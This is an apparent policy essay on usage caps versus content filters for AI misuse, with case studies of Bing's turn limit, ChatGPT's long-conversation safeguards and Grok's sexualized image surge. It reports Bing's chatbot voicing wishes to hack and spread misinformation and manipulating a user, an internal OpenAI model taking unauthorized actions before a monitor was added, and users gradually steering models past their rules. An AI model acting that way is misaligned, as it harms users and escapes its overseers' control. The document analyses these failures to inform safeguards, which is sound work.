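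Some harmful projects consist of requests that look innocent one at a time. A filter that judges each request separately might catch only 5 percent of them. If it still flags 0.5 percent of harmless requests, a cap can stop as many harmful requests while blocking half as many harmless ones, but neither tool stops much of the project. A cap helps more when the project needs many answers. At 50 answers a day, collecting 10,000 would take 200 days. The developer could instead look for patterns across an account's whole history, which might identify the project sooner but requires keeping more of what users write.

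When a new kind of misuse appears, there may be no filter for it yet, and a cap can serve as a stopgap. If the harm is half the value of the service, the 25 percent cut calculated earlier prevents a quarter of the harm and reduces the value to users by about 6 percent while engineers build a filter. Once a filter as good as the one in the example is ready, the developer should remove nearly all of the cap.

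If somebody publishes a way past a filter, others can copy it, and the catch rate may drop to zero for everyone until the developer fixes the fault. A 10 percent chance of a month-long failure raises the expected number of harmful requests that get through from 5 to 14.5, still far fewer than the 93 that would get through under a cap that burdens users equally. But a cap can be useful as insurance alongside the filter, because it does not depend on recognizing content. If 100 attackers could each send 1,000 harmful requests before the fix, a limit of 50 per person would reduce the total from 100,000 to 5,000, provided they did not open more accounts.

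A usage cap limits total harm only if the harm from each request is also limited. If a cap allows at most *N* requests and none can do more than *h* of damage, the total cannot exceed *Nh*. For example, if each spam message does at most $2 of damage, a cap of 5,000 messages limits the total to $10,000. If a single answer could help someone start an epidemic, no useful value of *h* exists. A cap may still make an epidemic less likely, but it does not limit how much harm one would do.

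Regulators in Santiago, Chile, have used a ceiling of this kind for dust from about 600 stationary sources, such as industrial boilers. *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero, 2004) describes how they could inspect the equipment but could not see how many hours it ran. They multiplied each source's emission rate by its maximum possible output and required permits to cover that amount. A government that can inspect a developer's filter but not its usage records would have the same problem. The developer has the opposite problem, because it can count requests exactly but knows little about how harmful each one is.

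Montero shows that a regulator who can observe only the technology cannot get both output and emissions right. In the model, tradable permits usually save money but can lead to more pollution than a uniform standard. This can happen when firms that clean up more also produce less, so a larger share of output comes from dirtier firms. Strict filters could have a similar effect on the AI industry by sending users to developers with weak ones.

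### Displacement and Mexico City's driving restrictions

So far the model has assumed that blocked requests disappear, but some will move to another account, product or model. Mexico City's driving restrictions show how much this can matter. Since November 1989, the city has banned most vehicles from driving one weekday per week, based on the last digit of the license plate. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) used frequent readings from pollution monitoring stations and found no evidence of cleaner air for any pollutant with any of its statistical methods.

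According to a summary of the research in Resources, the restrictions initially applied to 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 a day. Some drivers bought a second car with a different final digit, usually a used one with high emissions. Others took taxis, which were among the dirtiest vehicles in the city. Pollution late at night and on weekends rose relative to weekdays, which suggests that people also moved trips to hours when the ban did not apply.

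In July 2008, the city extended the ban to Saturdays, and officials predicted that vehicle emissions would fall by more than 15 percent. Davis (2017), in *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City*, looked for a sudden change in pollution on the date the Saturday ban began, after allowing for weather, season and longer trends. Carbon monoxide fell by 2.8 percent, but the average effect across eight pollutants was close to zero. Nearly all drivers obeyed the rule, so weak enforcement does not explain the result. Bus and train use did not rise either. Davis thinks many drivers got rides from others or took taxis.

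The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a cap blocks a share *x* of harmful requests, and a share *d* of those reappears elsewhere, where each does *m* times as much damage. The cap then reduces total harm by *x*(1 − *dm*) instead of *x*. If half of the blocked requests move to a product where they do twice the damage, total harm stays the same, and if they do three times the damage, it rises.

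Users can also take harmful requests elsewhere after a filter blocks them, but a filter gives fewer people a reason to leave. A 95 percent cap pushes out nearly everyone, including people who had no harmful plans and may end up with a less careful developer. Honest users lose less from a cap if they can switch to a similar chatbot, because they lose only the difference in quality between the two. The 90 percent loss in the model is therefore an upper estimate when there are good alternatives. However, easier switching also makes a cap less effective.

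Exemptions from a cap can influence what people choose. Barahona, Gallego and Montero (2020), in *Vintage-Specific Driving Restrictions*, studied a program that Santiago introduced in 1992, under which old, polluting cars face heavy limits and newer, cleaner ones face none. This gives drivers who want to avoid the limits a reason to buy a cleaner car. An AI developer could similarly set tight caps for anonymous accounts and loose ones for customers who prove who they are. The easiest way to get more use would then be to prove one's identity, which would also make misuse easier to trace.

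### Who pays for caps and filters

Driving restrictions cost the government little, but Davis points out that drivers bear a cost. Davis estimated that the Saturday ban cost them about $2 to $7.50 per vehicle for each restricted day, or $72 million to $270 million a year in total. Reducing both particulates and ozone by 10 percent on Saturdays would have been worth about $150 million, so the ban might not have been worth the cost even if it had achieved that.

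A usage cap is similarly cheap to build, since the developer already counts requests for billing. Most of the loss falls on users, who can't use the model as much. A developer that charges by the token also loses revenue, but one that sells flat subscriptions saves computing power when subscribers use the model less. Such a developer may find a cap attractive even when the loss to users is much greater than the harm it prevents.

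A developer that uses a filter pays staff to define what it should block, collect and label examples, test the system, handle complaints, and update it as people find ways past it. The developer also pays for the computing power the filter uses on every request, including harmless ones. Customers may cover some of these costs through higher prices, and they also face delays, false positives and any loss of privacy when staff review what they wrote.

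Some of these costs don't depend on how many people use the model, which favors large developers. Suppose these fixed costs are $500,000 a year. If the service is worth $100 million to its users, the filter's total cost, including false positives, is $1 million, as much as a 10 percent cut in use would cost. If the service is worth $1 million, the total is $505,000. A 95 percent cut in use would still cost more than that, but the small developer could stop half of the harmful requests with a cap for about half the cost of the filter. Renting a filter from another company might be cheaper still.

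False positives also fall unevenly on users. If biologists send 20,000 of the million requests and receive 4,000 of the 5,000 false positives, the filter wrongly blocks one in five of their requests, compared with about one in a thousand for everyone else. A uniform cap spreads the burden more widely. A developer that sees only the overall error rate could easily miss how often its filter wrongly blocks one profession. Moving the filter's threshold changes which users are wrongly blocked as well as how much harm gets through.

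The value of what a targeted rule blocks can also be hard to predict. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, studied a large American emissions trading program that charged every source the same permit price, although the damage from pollution depends on where it is released. They estimated that a differentiated trading scheme, with terms adjusted to the damage from each source, did worse than the simple one because reducing emissions cost more than expected, even though such adjustments should help in theory. Differentiated prices did better than differentiated quantities.

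A filter could do worse than expected for the same reason if the harmless requests it blocks are unusually valuable. In the million-request example, those requests would have to be worth about 180 times the average for a 95 percent cap to deprive users of less value than the filter does. With a less accurate filter, that multiple would be much smaller. The result on prices also suggests that, instead of refusing every flagged request, a developer could impose a small burden, such as an identity check, that people with valuable and legitimate requests would be willing to accept.

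### Changing the rules as evidence comes in

A temporary cap is more useful if the developer learns something while it is in place. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a release in two stages. If the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the expected benefit, the regulator allows full release. If it is larger, the regulator permits a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The paper mentions Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary example.

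In the model, the chance of learning about the harm is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *μ* is the number of test users, *κ* is the number that would make learning certain, and *α* is less than one. If *α* is 0.5 and *κ* is 100,000, a test with 1,000 people has a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm, and a test with 25,000 has a 50 percent chance. The first few testers raise the chance the most, so some testing is always worthwhile if, as in the model, running a test has no fixed costs. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If release is irreversible, the regulator has to decide at the start whether to allow it.

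Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this limit on the number of users to a tax because it works whatever developers privately believe about the risks, whereas Weitzman's argument compares slopes. They assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and that regulators cannot observe how optimistic. A tax on actual damage then deters developers too little, because they expect to pay less than the regulator expects them to. A tax on expected damage would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who could lower their tax by pretending to be less optimistic.

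A test must be large enough to reveal rare harms. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, testers who behave like ordinary users would have to send about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance that at least one was harmful. Carefully selected testers probably misuse a model less often than the public does, so a test that finds no harmful requests is weak evidence that a full release would be safe.

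Limiting use can also delay the discovery of harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a technology that people can learn is harmful only by adopting it. Suppose the chance that it is harmful is 20 percent. If half the economy adopts it and no harm appears, the chance falls to 11 percent. If only a tenth adopts it and no harm appears, the chance falls only to 18 percent. Gans concludes that making companies liable for damage is often better than restricting a technology in advance.

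The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about what developers believe. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that charging for actual damage works under that assumption, as long as developers can pay. The case for a limited release is therefore strongest when developers and regulators disagree about the danger, or when the possible damage is more than the developer could pay for. Both may be true of the most capable AI models.

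A developer can keep adjusting a cap after release. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) shows that quantity limits can achieve the ideal result if regulators update them and firms can move allowances between periods. Suppose the cap is two hours a week, as in the steep-harm example, but demand is high for two weeks, so ideal use is 2.25 hours a week. The developer discovers this only after the first week and sets the second week's allowance at 2.5 hours to make up for the shortfall. If the user expected this and could borrow time from the second week, they would use 2.25 hours in each week.

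The price of American sulfur dioxide permits behaved somewhat like this. From 2004, it responded to a proposed rule that would not take effect until 2010, because companies could save permits for later. A tax would have stayed the same until the government changed it. But the permit price collapsed after regulators reconsidered the rule and courts struck it down. Pizer and Prest find that a fixed price can be better when politics, rather than new evidence about costs and benefits, drives many of the policy changes.

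Most AI usage caps lack the flexibility that makes this work. Unused messages expire, and users cannot borrow from next week. Letting users save messages would also be risky where long sessions cause the harm. And changes to AI limits often have little to do with safety, as when Anthropic doubled Claude Code's allowances after its data center deal.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) addresses this problem for a regulator who is still learning about a technology and does not know what companies have learned. The best policy by its standard, which guards against the worst case, is a quota that changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A safety cap would then rise when tests or experience showed less danger than expected, but not because a new data center opened.

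## Long conversations: Bing's turn limit and ChatGPT's context-aware safeguards

Chatbots can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In 2023 Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, with more serious consequences, and instead trained its models to notice and remember warning signs.

### Microsoft limits Bing conversations

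Microsoft launched a preview of its new Bing search engine, which included a chatbot, on February 7, 2023. At first, people could chat for as long as they liked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a review of the first week, 71 percent of testers gave the answers a thumbs up, and a few conversations lasted two hours.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had a conversation of that length on Valentine's Day. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. It also declared its love for Roose and argued that his marriage was unhappy. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022 and accused them of being rude.

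Microsoft said in its review that the chatbot could become repetitive, or answer in an unintended tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought the likely causes were that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never see the tone problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said that the model drifted further from reality the further a user pushed it that way, and that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations (Fortune, 2023).

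Microsoft capped Bing chats on February 17, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's context, the material it uses to write a reply. To justify the limit, Microsoft cited usage data in which the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

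Microsoft began to loosen the limits within days and had raised them seven times by June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Other changes around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | |
| The following week | 6 | 60 | Restrictions on some topics, including feelings |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Labels for different parts of the context; ordinary searches stop counting |
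| Early March | 8 | 100 | Choice of tone; turn counter; fixes for defensive replies |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | Test of shorter, quicker replies in one mode |
| After March 24 | 20 | 200 | Image and video search in chat |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Old conversations can continue under the new limit |

When Microsoft announced the increase to six turns, it said it had imposed the cap because of "a handful of cases" that its internal testing would not normally find. Users had asked for longer conversations, and the company promised to bring them back.

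The most relevant change to the system came on February 24. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) describes how Microsoft began to label the user's questions, the chatbot's earlier replies and the search results in the text that Bing's model processes, so that the model could tell them apart. This addressed the confusion that Microsoft had blamed for some of the bad replies. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said Microsoft needed the labels in place before it could allow more turns.

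Microsoft also restricted talk about feelings in conversations of any length. These restrictions seem to have gone too far, since Microsoft announced in early March that it had fixed behavior that "unnecessarily constrained responses". When Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns, its executive Yusuf Mehdi credited engineers' progress on quality, in a post reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). Five days later, as OnMSFT reported, the limit reached 15 turns, the length at which trouble had appeared a month earlier.

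Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) dates the 30-turn limit to June 1. After this increase, the limit lost most of its original purpose. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), Parakhin wrote that September that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit now mainly slowed down bots. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported that Microsoft dropped the daily limit for free users in January 2024. That April, Microsoft announced the end of both limits for business customers, who also got priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

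### Why a turn limit suited Bing

Weitzman's rule favors a limit over a fee when marginal harm rises faster than marginal value falls. Microsoft's figures are too vague to measure either rate, but they suggest roughly how value and harm changed as conversations got longer. Most people got what they wanted from a few turns, so the value of further turns fell quickly for them. Harm was apparently close to zero in short conversations and began to rise at about 15 turns.

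Some invented numbers show how much damage a disturbing reply would have to do for a limit to be better than a fee. Suppose the first question is worth *v* to an enthusiast, and the value of each further turn falls in a straight line to zero at turn 50. Marginal value then falls by *v*/50 per turn. Suppose also that the chance of a disturbing reply is zero up to turn 15 and rises by one percentage point with each turn after that. If a disturbing reply does damage *D*, marginal harm rises by *D*/100 per turn after turn 15, and a limit is better than a fee if *D* is more than twice *v*. That condition is easy to meet, since *v* is only the value of one answer from a search engine. For someone who loses interest after five turns, *D* would have to be more than 20 times *v*, but the choice hardly matters because that person stops before turn 15.

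The bend in the harm curve also makes the limit easy to set. The enthusiast's best limit is about 18 turns if *D* is 20 times *v*, and just under 16 if *D* is 100 times *v*. Microsoft therefore needed to know only roughly how many turns into a conversation disturbing replies began, not how much damage each one did.

By this measure, the five-turn limit was too strict. But Microsoft chose it ten days after launch, when the company had seen only a few bad cases and could not be sure that shorter conversations were safe.

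A session limit also suited this problem because users usually get around such a limit by starting a new conversation, and here doing so cleared the text that confused the model. A filter would have been harder to build at short notice because it would have had to catch both declarations of love and arguments about the date, which have little in common and which Microsoft had not anticipated.

The daily limit is harder to justify by Microsoft's explanation, which concerned only long sessions. Ten new conversations of five turns each should have confused the model no more than one. The daily limit probably had more to do with server load or automated use, though that is an inference.

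The usage figures don't show how many people the session limit affected. If Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages is 25 turns, and the share of conversations that ended between turn 5 and turn 25 is unknown. The limit would have cut short at least 1 percent of conversations and possibly many more.

Those conversations may also have been unusually valuable to the people having them. In its first-week review, Microsoft said people were using the chatbot for social entertainment and to explore the world in general, which it had not fully foreseen. The five-turn limit left little room for either use. Someone working through a complicated search had to explain it again after every fifth reply. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media.

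It is also hard to say how much the limit itself achieved. Microsoft changed the model, the topic restrictions and the limits within the same few weeks, and its posts about the limits give no rates of disturbing replies before or after. A five-turn limit must have prevented failures that occurred only after 15 turns, but it is unclear whether the later increases were safe because of the labels, the other fixes or the enthusiasts' loss of interest.

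### Weaker safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

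The post followed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. According to the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as the teenager did. If so, the safeguards failed despite many warning signs.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, notes that Anthropic has also described the challenge of keeping a model safe over a whole conversation. All the companies it discusses have filters that react to particular words or phrases in a single message, but a user can gradually lead a model away from its rules over a long conversation or several sessions.

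*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) proposes a test using simulated patients and describes a harm that such filters would probably miss. A chatbot can comfort a user over many turns until the user depends on it, without any single message being an obvious violation.

Chatbots can also become less safe after a single objection from the user, which can come well before any plausible turn limit. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, evaluated 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80 percent of the chatbots, unless they had been instructed to expect teenage users.

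The harm can also develop over a much longer period than one session. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides of people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months, though it does not claim that they show how the harm came about. A session limit like Bing's would not stop someone from returning every day.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

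OpenAI first tried to improve its models' responses within a conversation. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moved sensitive messages to a model designed to handle them with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system routed each message separately and that the switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). This resembles a fallback to a less capable model, except that OpenAI chose the other model for how it handles sensitive messages.

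On October 3, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model. To test it, the company built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 percent of the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77 percent for its predecessor.

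Automated graders produced the 91 percent figure, and what counts as a good response is somewhat uncertain. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses about mental health, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

These measures still left a gap when someone revealed an intention in one chat and asked a related, innocent-looking question in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, such as suicide, self-harm or violence against others. It also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context when deciding whether to calm the conversation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

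OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations in which the danger became clear only over time, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how many responses are still unsafe. If the figures are relative improvements, a 50 percent gain could mean that safe responses rose from 40 to 60 percent, leaving four in ten unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, leaving one in ten. Failure rates should be much lower in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the tests.

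The company also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with someone in a later conversation. But OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

Keeping the burden on harmless users small is important because dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that identified 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,425 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. Those mistakes would be a serious problem if a flag ended the conversation, but if it only leads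 to a more careful answer, OpenAI can err on the side of flagging.

The summaries also reduce privacy, since people who talk about suicide may not expect a company to keep notes on what they say. *AI and Suicide Prevention* treats the balance between privacy and risk assessment as unresolved.

There is little outside evidence on the summaries. *SAFE-Teen* found persistent failures in November 2026, but it tested models through their APIs, so it probably did not test safety summaries, which OpenAI describes as part of ChatGPT. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reported that eight US states are suing OpenAI over alleged risks to vulnerable users.

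### Why OpenAI did not limit length

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Bing's limit is the break reminder introduced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). During long sessions, users see a message asking whether it is a good time for a break. Unlike the daily time limits that some companion chatbots set for minors, the reminder lets users continue by clicking "Keep chatting".

OpenAI's posts on these safeguards do not explain why it chose a reminder over a cap, but they suggest several possible reasons.

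Long conversations had become much more valuable. In 2023 most Bing users wanted a search result. By May 2024, a business customer who used Microsoft's Copilot at work was complaining about being told to start a new chat (Zhamatix, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*). By 2026 some tasks depended on very long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which would have been impossible under a short limit.

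Longer sessions could still lead to more harm. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and an internal model took actions nobody had authorized. The company suspended access to it, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then restored limited access and kept long sessions. The suspension was a temporary quantity limit that gave OpenAI time to build a more targeted control. ChatGPT's ordinary users were not using this model, but the example shows why a general limit on length would have sacrificed more in 2026 than in 2023.

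A cap could also cut someone off at a dangerous moment, because it would apply at the same turn whether the person was discussing suicide or planning a holiday. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it wanted ChatGPT to be there for people who were struggling, which is difficult to reconcile with a fixed cutoff. Anthropic made a similar judgment that month when it let Claude end some abusive conversations but directed it not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

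Clearing the context solved Bing's problem, but it would have mixed effects for a user at risk of suicide. A fresh conversation might restore the model's original safe behavior, including the referral to a hotline. But it would also remove the earlier warning signs, so a later request could look harmless to the model.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to avoid a strict cap, which would probably have driven away some customers. The company says it does not measure success by time spent, but it does track whether people return and hopes that those who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe.

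A developer could combine the two approaches by starting a fresh context after a certain number of turns and carrying a safety summary into it. This would keep some of the benefit of Bing's reset without losing the warning signs, and the person could keep talking. They would still lose the rest of the context, which would matter most to people doing long and complicated work. A developer could reduce that loss by resetting only conversations that a filter had already flagged.

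## Grok's image tool: a paywall, then a block on undressing real people

In early January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made millions of sexualized images, often by altering photos of real women and children. Many of the victims had never used Grok, whereas long conversations with Bing or ChatGPT mostly put the user at risk. X first tried a general restriction, limiting the feature to paying subscribers. Six days later it introduced a targeted one, blocking edits that undressed real people, the kind that had caused the outcry.

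### Two restrictions in six days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok and also owned X. It has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. X users can send Grok a request in a public conversation, where everyone can see the answer. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that one public request on X did what used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating a fake intimate image in private and publishing it elsewhere.

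X introduced the editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent. It was free with daily limits, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted, so usage was capped from the start. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images on Grok's public account. The count rose fourteenfold, from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The daily limits applied to each person and did not cap the number of users.

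By January 3, a post from the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The restrictions came the following week.

| Date | Rule on X | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| December 29 | Anyone may edit photos free, up to a daily limit | Everything |
| January 8–9 | Requests to the public Grok account require a paid subscription | Other free editing routes on X; Grok's own app and website |
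| January 14 | The Grok account may not edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers; X also blocks new images of this kind in places where they are illegal | Grok's own app and website |

The last of these rules is a geoblock, which depends on the user's location. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement that the geoblock applied to both the Grok account and the version of Grok inside X.

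Neither restriction fully worked at first. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* reported that the paywall covered only Grok's public replies, and that people could still edit pictures on X without paying. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures there a day after the second announcement.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that the Grok account posted from January 1 to 7. One model looked for women and the other for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. By their conservative estimate, at least 41 percent of the account's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

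The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images (65 percent) as sexualized and judged that 101 of those probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, that gives about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 of children. Because the sample had only 101 such cases, the true number of images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and mistakes about age would widen that range. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined another 20,000 images and found that 2 percent of the people in them appeared to be minors, a higher share than in the first sample.

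The Center's broad definition included anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore not have harmed any specific person.

The highest share came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed the Grok account for 24 hours. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or 85 percent of the account's output, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Oh's figures imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times count averages more than 20,000 images an hour over the nine days. Oh may have picked a quieter day or counted differently.

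### The paywall as a fee and an identity check

The paywall was a crude way of using price to limit use. A subscription cost about $8 a month, with no extra charge per image, and people who already subscribed paid no more than before. The paywall also served as a weak identity check, because subscribers had to provide payment details.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, though they give no figure. A subscriber could still get the same picture on January 10 that a free user could have got on January 7. Those who stopped were probably people joining in a craze or people who only wanted to touch up a holiday photo. People determined to harass someone were more likely to pay. Users altered pictures of women including Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting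 her were already verified.

Critics mainly objected that X was now charging for a harmful feature. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had merely turned a tool for making unlawful images into "a premium service". Lefkowitz, in an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues, argued that the paid tier monetized the feature without addressing the underlying risk. Virginia's attorney general later made the same point in court.

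This objection has some support in economics. A pollution tax charges the polluter, who then has a reason to clean up. X, whose product was doing the damage, instead collected the subscription fee, so it had a reason to keep its paying customers. The size of that incentive is unknown because no published count covers how many people subscribed to make these images.

X argued that the paywall would keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. A subscriber with a credit card on file is, at least in theory, easier to identify, and the company says it acts against accounts and notifies the police when people try to break its safeguards. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, replied that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after they have made the picture. St. Clair added that the approach leaves victims to report each case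 and the police to find the culprit.

People already disputed that a paid X account was a sign of trustworthiness. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the accounts' blue checkmarks deceptive and thought they could expose users to scams. X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

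Grok's first image tool, in 2024, was also open only to subscribers, but it still led to a flood of offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities, according to the Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*.

A general restriction was still easier to justify here than in the earlier example, where only 100 of a million requests were harmful. If 65 percent of images are sexualized, a rule that blocks images at random blocks almost two sexualized images for every one that isn't. But such a high share is an even better reason to switch the feature off for everyone until a filter is ready, and X left it open to subscribers for another six days.

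### Demand and harm rose together

During the surge, people wanted many more images at the same time as the average image became more harmful. In Weitzman's framework, this positive covariance favors a limit over a fee.

The Center estimated that 65 percent of Grok's images were sexualized during the surge. If the share before the surge was 5 percent (an invented figure) and each sexualized image did $10 of damage, the expected harm per image rose from 50 cents to $6.50. A fee of 50 cents an image would have been correct in December but far too low in January, when people were making fourteen times as many images.

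A ceiling on Grok's total output would have worked better. If X had set it at twice the December rate, the account could have posted at most about 620,000 images during the nine-day surge, about 86 percent fewer than it did. The ceiling would have taken effect before anyone at X understood the problem. But it would also have turned away many harmless users, because the allowance would have gone to whoever asked first.

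The claim that harm per image rose is partly an inference, because the published samples begin on December 29 at the earliest. X also had a commercial reason not to impose such a ceiling. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the previous few days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

### What got past the block

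The January 14 block was a targeted control, and it applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikini pictures but still produced images of women in slightly less revealing clothes.

The best evidence on the following weeks comes from Fontana and colleagues. X had declined their request for data, so they used their own ten accounts to collect recent public conversations with Grok at random times between February 19 and March 27. Of about 2 million conversations, 51,477 included an image Grok had generated, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied.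 One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041.

In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those cases, the share is 2.94 percent. The researchers could not verify consent in any case. The share was in the low single digits on most days and peaked once at slightly more than 6 percent, so one unusual day doesn't explain the result.

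X's filter may have been too narrow. Swimwear, the example X had named, appeared in only about 5 percent of the confirmed cases, while far more made the picture more revealing in other ways. Three quarters combined at least two kinds of change, many of which would look harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to check the original photo, the request and the result together, across the whole conversation.

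Their own detector suggests that a better filter was feasible. The reviewer rejected 1,117 of its flags, about 2.3 percent of the conversations that were not confirmed cases. In a validation sample of 200, the detector missed very few genuine cases. A filter that accurate, applied before publication, would have stopped most of these images and wrongly blocked about one harmless image in 43. Its accuracy would probably have fallen over time as people looked for ways around it, and it would have needed a large model to check every image.

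A small number of accounts produced much of the harm. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of those who asked Grok for images. The 170 users with more than one case produced 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active produced 20 percent. If X had banned each account after its first case in the sample, and nobody had returned with a new account, 687 cases, or 45 percent, would not have happened.

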